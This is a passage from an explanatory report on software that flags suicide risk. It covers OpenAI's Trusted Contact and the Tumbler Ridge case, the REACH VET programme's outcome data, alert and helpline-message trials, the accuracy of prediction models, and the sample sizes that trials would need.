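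OpenAI later reported that safe responses in suicide and self-harm cases had improved by 39% on GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model. It credits this to work on recognising risks that become clear only over time. The result again concerns the chatbot's replies and comes from the company's own tests.

There are also no published figures on missed cases or on what happens after a notice. OpenAI could learn something about outcomes without seeing private conversations between the user and the contact. For example, it could ask contacts whether they reached the user and whether the notice seemed justified. It could also ask users who agreed to a follow-up how they were a month later.

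### The account that reviewers did not report

The Trusted Contact procedure relies on a person to recognise and act on the serious cases that the software finds. In an earlier case involving threats to others, OpenAI's software flagged a dangerous user, but the company's employees decided not to tell the police.

In June 2025, Jesse Van Rootselaar, a Canadian teenager, described scenes of gun violence to ChatGPT over several days. An automated system flagged the posts, and about a dozen OpenAI employees debated whether to call the police, according to Castanet's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity raised alarm bells at OpenAI*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report based on anonymous sources. Some employees urged the company to call, but its leaders decided against it, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI employees warned about Canada shooting suspect months ago*. OpenAI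 banned the account.

On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, including five pupils at the local secondary school, and then killed herself. OpenAI contacted the police after the attack. In CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026), the company said the activity had not indicated "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", which its rules required for a referral. It also said that an unannounced police visit can be distressing and that referrals raise privacy concerns. Similar objections apply to the police visits that followed some of Facebook's suicide alerts.

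By these accounts, the employees recognised a possible danger and disagreed about it, and the company then applied a strict rule for acting. They had not overlooked the messages or approved the software's output without thinking, so more careful reading might have made no difference. The same could happen with Trusted Contact, although OpenAI's standard there is lower, since a reviewer need only find that a conversation "may indicate" a serious concern.

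Nobody can say whether a referral would have prevented the attack. Local police had already visited Van Rootselaar's home several times over mental health concerns and had temporarily removed firearms.

The ban did not keep her off ChatGPT either. Castanet's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* reports that OpenAI discovered another account only after the police had named her. Banning a user can mean that the company loses track of someone it has just judged dangerous, even though a ban may look like a compromise between doing nothing and calling the police.

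OpenAI then changed its procedure. In a letter to Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, it wrote that mental health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases. It also relaxed its criteria, because a user who poses an imminent risk might not mention a target, a weapon and a time. Under the new rules, it would refer the account it banned in June 2025. The company also promised a direct point of contact for the Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return.

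Looser criteria will also send the police to more people who would never have hurt anyone. In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, Geist (2026) favours greater openness from AI companies over more police referrals.

Osman (2026), in *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*, reports that Solomon asked OpenAI to reassess every message it had flagged in the past year. Outsiders could begin to judge the new threshold and its drawbacks if OpenAI published how many more cases it would now refer and what the police found when they followed them up.

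The facts behind OpenAI's original decision not to call the police are still in dispute. In September 2026, the magazine Mother Jones published what it said were details of the chats, without disclosing its sources. CityNews' *'Horrifying': Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter's AI chats* (2026) summarises the magazine's claim that OpenAI had closed one account because Van Rootselaar asked for advice about mass killings at a well-known shopping mall. If that is accurate, the chats mentioned a target, though not the one she later attacked, so the lack of a named target would not explain why OpenAI didn't call the police. OpenAI did not respond to questions about the article. The police were still investigating, and the government of British Columbia, survivors and witnesses were suing the company.

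## Whether contacting flagged patients prevents suicide attempts

Cerebral's specialists saw worrying messages within minutes, but nobody measured whether fewer patients attempted suicide as a result. The same evidence is missing for Facebook, the school systems and OpenAI. The best outcome data come from REACH VET, a programme run by the Veterans Health Administration (VHA), which provides health care to American veterans. Its software scans health records rather than messages, but it is still relevant because clinicians follow up the flags and researchers compared later suicide attempts and deaths among flagged patients with those among similar patients outside the programme.

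### How REACH VET works

Once a month, a model estimates each patient's risk of suicide over the next 30 days from data such as diagnoses, medication, hospital visits and earlier attempts. It flags the 0.1% of patients at highest risk. In 2021 that was about 6,800 people a month, according to *Retraining the veterans health administration's REACH VET suicide risk prediction model*.

A coordinator tells a clinician about each flagged patient. The clinician reviews the patient's treatment and contacts the patient. Together, the clinician and patient may write a safety plan for a crisis, arrange more frequent contact or work on ways to cope with stress.

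Results from REACH VET are evidence about the effects of contacting patients, not about how well reviewers filter out false alarms. Its flags are forecasts, so a VHA clinician can't judge whether one is correct the way a social network moderator can, and instead decides what care the patient needs.

Contacting flagged patients took time to become routine. In *Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment*, McCarthy, Cooper and colleagues (2021) report that staff tried to contact 43% of flagged patients in March 2017 and reached 32%. By December 2018, they tried to contact 86% and reached 61%.

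### Fewer documented attempts

The model tends to flag people at a bad time, for instance soon after a suicide attempt, so many would improve without any help. This regression to the mean also complicated the Weibo study.

To allow for it, McCarthy and colleagues ran the model on records from 2014 and 2015, before the programme existed, to find the patients it would have flagged. For both periods they also identified patients just below the cut-off, in the top 0.3% for risk but not the top 0.1%. The four groups contained 173,313 people. The table shows how the share of patients with a documented attempt changed from the six months before the flag to the six months after it.

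| Period | Top 0.1% | Just below the cut-off | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the programme | −7 points | −3 points | −4 points |
| With the programme | −10 points | −4 points | −6 points |

The share of patients with a documented suicide attempt fell by 10 percentage points among those flagged by REACH VET and by 7 points among similar unflagged patients. The estimated effect of the program is 2 points, or about two fewer patients with a documented attempt for every 100 flagged. A simple before-and-after study would have credited the program with the whole 10-point drop.

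McCarthy and colleagues emphasise a larger figure, 5 points, which is adjusted for age and sex. The next table compares the two figures, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Effect over six months | Unadjusted | Adjusted for age and sex |
|---|---|---|
| Completed outpatient appointments per patient | +0.39 (0.09 to 0.70) | +0.31 (0.06 to 0.55) |
| Psychiatric admissions per patient | −0.06 (−0.08 to −0.05) | −0.08 (−0.10 to −0.05) |
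| Days with an emergency visit per patient | −0.05 (−0.09 to −0.01) | −0.03 (−0.06 to −0.01) |
| Patients with a new safety plan, if they had none | +3.6 points (2.7 to 4.6) | +7.7 points (5.6 to 9.7) |
| Patients with a documented attempt | −2 points (−3 to −2) | −5 points (−6 to −3) |
| Deaths by suicide | +0.05 points (−0.04 to 0.15) | +0.07 points (−0.06 to 0.19) |
| Deaths from any cause | −0.05 points (−0.37 to 0.26) | +0.01 points (−0.01 to 0.02) |

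The adjusted figures are hard to explain. The researchers recorded each patient's age and sex once, at the time of the flag, so adjusting for them should hardly alter a comparison of changes in the same people. Yet the adjusted effect on attempts is more than double the unadjusted one, and the adjusted interval for deaths from any cause is about 20 times narrower. These differences probably come from the type of statistical model rather than from age or sex, and 2 points is the safer estimate.

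Even that may not be entirely due to the programme. McCarthy and colleagues found that the groups had already been diverging slightly before the flag on every outcome except appointments. Fuller record-keeping could also make the drop after the flag look larger. A recorded attempt raises a patient's risk score, so if hospitals recorded attempts more fully in later years, more patients would have entered the top tier just after an attempt.

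Other problems could hide part of a real effect. Clinicians who watch a patient closely may learn of attempts that would otherwise go unrecorded. The analysis also includes everyone the model flagged, even the many patients staff never reached.

### No detectable effect on deaths

Among 30,288 flagged patients with cause-of-death data, 84 (0.28%) died by suicide within six months, compared with 92 of 36,602 (0.25%) in the earlier period. After allowing for the groups just below the cut-off, the researchers found no significant effect in either direction.

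In *The REACH VET Program and Mortality Outcomes Among Veterans at High Risk*, Dent, Cooper and McCarthy (2025) extended the comparison to patients flagged up to June 2021. They estimated hazard ratios, where a ratio below 1 means a lower suicide rate with the programme. The ratio was 1.18 after six months (0.83 to 1.69), 1.25 after a year (0.94 to 1.67) and 0.92 after two years (0.68 to 1.24). The two-year result is compatible with a suicide rate anywhere from about a third lower to a quarter higher.

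The programme could have reduced attempts without reducing deaths. Dent and colleagues point out that, compared with people who survive an attempt, people who die by suicide tend to be older, are more often men and use more lethal methods. They suggest that REACH VET may help this group less. The programme may also have prevented some deaths, but too few to detect. Or part of the fall in attempts may reflect hospitals' reporting habits, which affect death certificates less.

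Even a perfect intervention would prevent only a small share of veteran suicides, because most veterans who die by suicide are not flagged. *Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration’s REACH VET suicide prediction* found that the model missed 98.1% of suicides and that 0.05% of its flags were followed by a suicide. If clinicians had prevented every suicide among flagged patients, they would have prevented about one in fifty of all the suicides.

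The model missed a smaller share of suicides, 82.4%, among veterans involved in the criminal justice system. These veterans have one of the highest suicide rates among VHA patients, about 150 per 100,000 a year compared with 40 for other patients. Researchers have since retrained the model for this group.

### Why an assessment is not a prevented attempt

REACH VET contacts patients who may have no appointment. Researchers at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee instead alerted clinicians who were about to see the patient. *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening* (Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues, 2025) describes the randomised trial, which took place in neurology clinics that did not routinely ask every patient about suicide.

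When a patient checked in, a model used their health records to estimate the probability of a suicide attempt within 30 days. In the 8% of visits where the estimate was at least 2%, the software chose at random between two alerts. One was a pop-up window that interrupted the clinician, and the other was an easily overlooked note in the patient's summary panel.

| Result | Interrupting alert | Quiet alert |
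|---|---|---|
| Visits | 289 | 307 |
| Clinician decided to assess suicide risk | 42% | 4% |
| Clinician documented an assessment | 22% | 4% |

A year earlier, clinicians in the same clinics had documented an assessment in 8% of comparable visits. The interrupting alert therefore seems to have nearly tripled the rate, while the quiet one was no better than no alert. Clinicians who saw the interrupting alert documented only 63 of the 121 assessments they had chosen to make. Some may have asked about suicide without writing it down.

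The trial doesn't show that either alert made patients safer. Neither group's records showed any suicidal thoughts, attempts or psychiatric admissions in the 30 days after a visit, so the better alert could not have reduced them further. The lack of recorded attempts also casts doubt on the risk scores, because the average predicted risk was just over 3%, which would mean about 19 attempts among the 561 patients. The records could have missed attempts treated at other hospitals, but probably not that many.

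An assessment prevents an attempt only if the patient admits to suicidal thoughts, the clinician offers something that works, and the patient accepts it. In *Implementing Machine Learning Models for Suicide Risk Prediction in Clinical Practice*, Bentley, Zuromski and colleagues (2022) cite research in which up to three-quarters of patients who died by suicide had denied suicidal thoughts at their last health care visit. Some may have been hiding them, and others may have become suicidal after the visit.

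Suppose 1,000 alerts concern 30 patients who would otherwise attempt suicide within a month, and the pop-up leads to an assessment for an extra 18% of them, or about five people. If half of those five answer truthfully and treatment prevents one in five of their attempts, the alerts prevent about half an attempt, or one for every 2,000 alerts. The trial suggests that the true risk is below 3%, in which case preventing one attempt would take more than 2,000 alerts.

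Each pop-up also takes some of a clinician's attention. Over half of the 40 hospital clinicians in Bentley and colleagues' study said they already received too many automated alerts, and some worried about legal liability if a patient came to harm after a warning.

### An automated message on Koko

Koko was an app where anonymous users, mostly young, posted about their problems and supported one another. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment and Intervention* (2019), Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock tested whether an automated message could persuade users in crisis to contact a helpline or similar service.

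The classifier acted alone when its confidence was above 0.95. Three trained moderators judged only the posts it classified with less confidence, on average within 77 seconds. No clinician or counsellor contacted the 1,580 users whose posts the system identified as a possible crisis.

All participants saw a list of crisis services. In the treatment group, the app also asked how likely they were to use one. Those who said they were unlikely to do so could choose a reason and read a short reply. For example, a user who feared that a helpline would send the police learned that this happens in fewer than 1% of cases.

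A few hours later, the app asked users whether they had tried any of the services. In the treatment group 48.9% said yes, compared with 39.8% in the control group. The relative increase was 23%, with a confidence interval from 3% to 46%. But only 41% of users answered. If none of the others had tried a service, the shares would be 20.5% and 16.1%.

These answers may not be reliable. Of the users who had said in the app that they were not in crisis at all, 41% later reported using a crisis service. Jaroszewski and colleagues suspect that some had been hiding a crisis, but some may have answered carelessly or given the answer they thought was expected. The *Statistical Analysis Plan* is dated August 2018, almost a year after recruitment ended, and one of the researchers co-founded Koko.

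Van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline*, adapted the idea in a Dutch trial that recorded what people clicked. The participants were visitors to a helpline's website who had severe suicidal thoughts but little intention of calling. Among those who finished the trial, 33.1% of people who read a reply to their own reason for not calling clicked through to the helpline, compared with 35.7% of those who read general advice, a difference that was not significant. People who read the tailored reply did say they were more likely to get in touch later, so an app judged only on what users said could have appeared to work.

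The two trials differ in country, audience and wording, so the Dutch result doesn't refute the Koko result. Neither trial shows whether a call from a person would have worked better, because both compared one automated page with another.

### Predicting an attempt and recognising a statement

The models behind REACH VET and the Vanderbilt alerts are designed to predict patients' future suicidal behavior. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) combined 53 studies of such models, most of them based on health records or registries. In studies that followed groups of patients over time, models for suicide had a recall of 45% and a specificity of 95%.

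If a model like this screened 100,000 patients, of whom 700 will die by suicide within a year, it would flag 315 of the 700 along with 4,965 others. Its precision would be 6%, and it would class more than half of the people who died as low risk.

The earlier formula for precision can also be written in terms of odds:

odds after a flag = odds before the flag × recall / (1 − specificity)

In the pooled results, the true positive rate was roughly 7 to 10 times the false positive rate. If it is 10 times as high, precision is 0.1% in the general population, where about 1 in 10,000 people die by suicide each year, and 17% among people recently treated in hospital for self-harm, 2% of whom die by suicide within a year.

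Spittal and colleagues conclude that the models are too inaccurate to screen patients or decide who gets treatment. They recommend that everyone treated in hospital for self-harm get an assessment of their needs and effective aftercare, whatever their score. Only three of the 53 studies had a low risk of bias, so the models may be less accurate than reported.

A counterargument is that an inexpensive response, like a helpline message, doesn't need an accurate model. Spittal and colleagues cite a simulation in which follow-up contact was cost-effective with a recall of only 17%, if specificity was 95%. They reply that most people who need help would still score too low to get it. That is a good reason not to withhold care because of a low score, but it is no objection to giving people with high scores an extra phone call.

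The findings apply only partly to software that screens messages. When the office worker types "Three more hours of this and I'll kill myself", a reader has to judge what she means now from evidence already in the message, and may misjudge it. Whether she will attempt suicide in the next three months also depends on things that haven't happened yet, such as losing her job or a friend coming to stay. Suicidal thoughts can change within hours, and most people who have them never make an attempt.

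This helps explain why Cerebral's software did so much better than models that predict suicide. Suppose a classifier recognised sincere statements perfectly, and 2% of the people who made such statements attempted suicide within a month. Its precision as a predictor of attempts would be 2%.

Software may therefore still be able to find crisis messages despite the weak results for prediction. Those results matter for the next decision, when a reviewer has to judge which of the people who sincerely say they want to die are in immediate danger.

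### How many people a trial would need

As with school monitoring, a trial that counts suicides has to be enormous, even among people at high risk. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need roughly

people per group = 16 × p × (1 − p) / d²

where p is the average risk in the two groups and d is the difference between them. Among patients flagged by REACH VET, 0.28% died by suicide within six months. If a better programme cut that by a tenth, to 0.252%, then p is 0.00266 and d is 0.00028. The trial would need about 541,000 people per group, or nearly 1.1 million altogether. REACH VET newly flagged about 1,900 patients a month in the period studied, so recruiting them would take almost 50 years.

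| Outcome within six months | Risk without the programme | People per group to detect a 10% reduction | People per group to detect a 20% reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death by suicide | 0.28% | 541,000 | 128,000 |
| Suicide attempt (illustrative risk) | 5% | 29,000 | 6,900 |

Other estimates vary with the period and method but are similarly large. McCarthy and colleagues calculated that they would need at least 430,598 observations to detect a 10% reduction over six months, and Dent and colleagues estimated about 1.4 million patients for a year. The German hate-crime study avoided this problem by using existing records instead of a trial.

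Trials that count attempts are much more practical. *Population-based outreach versus care as usual to prevent suicide attempt* describes a trial that used health records to find outpatients at increased risk. Researchers randomly assigned these patients to ordinary care or to an offer of one of two programmes, delivered mainly through secure online messages. In one, care managers contacted patients to assess their risk and arrange follow-up. The other taught coping skills online with support from a coach. The researchers could count later attempts from medical and death records without surveying patients.

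Simon and colleagues reported in 2022 that neither programme reduced self-harm. Patients offered the skills training harmed themselves more often than those in ordinary care.
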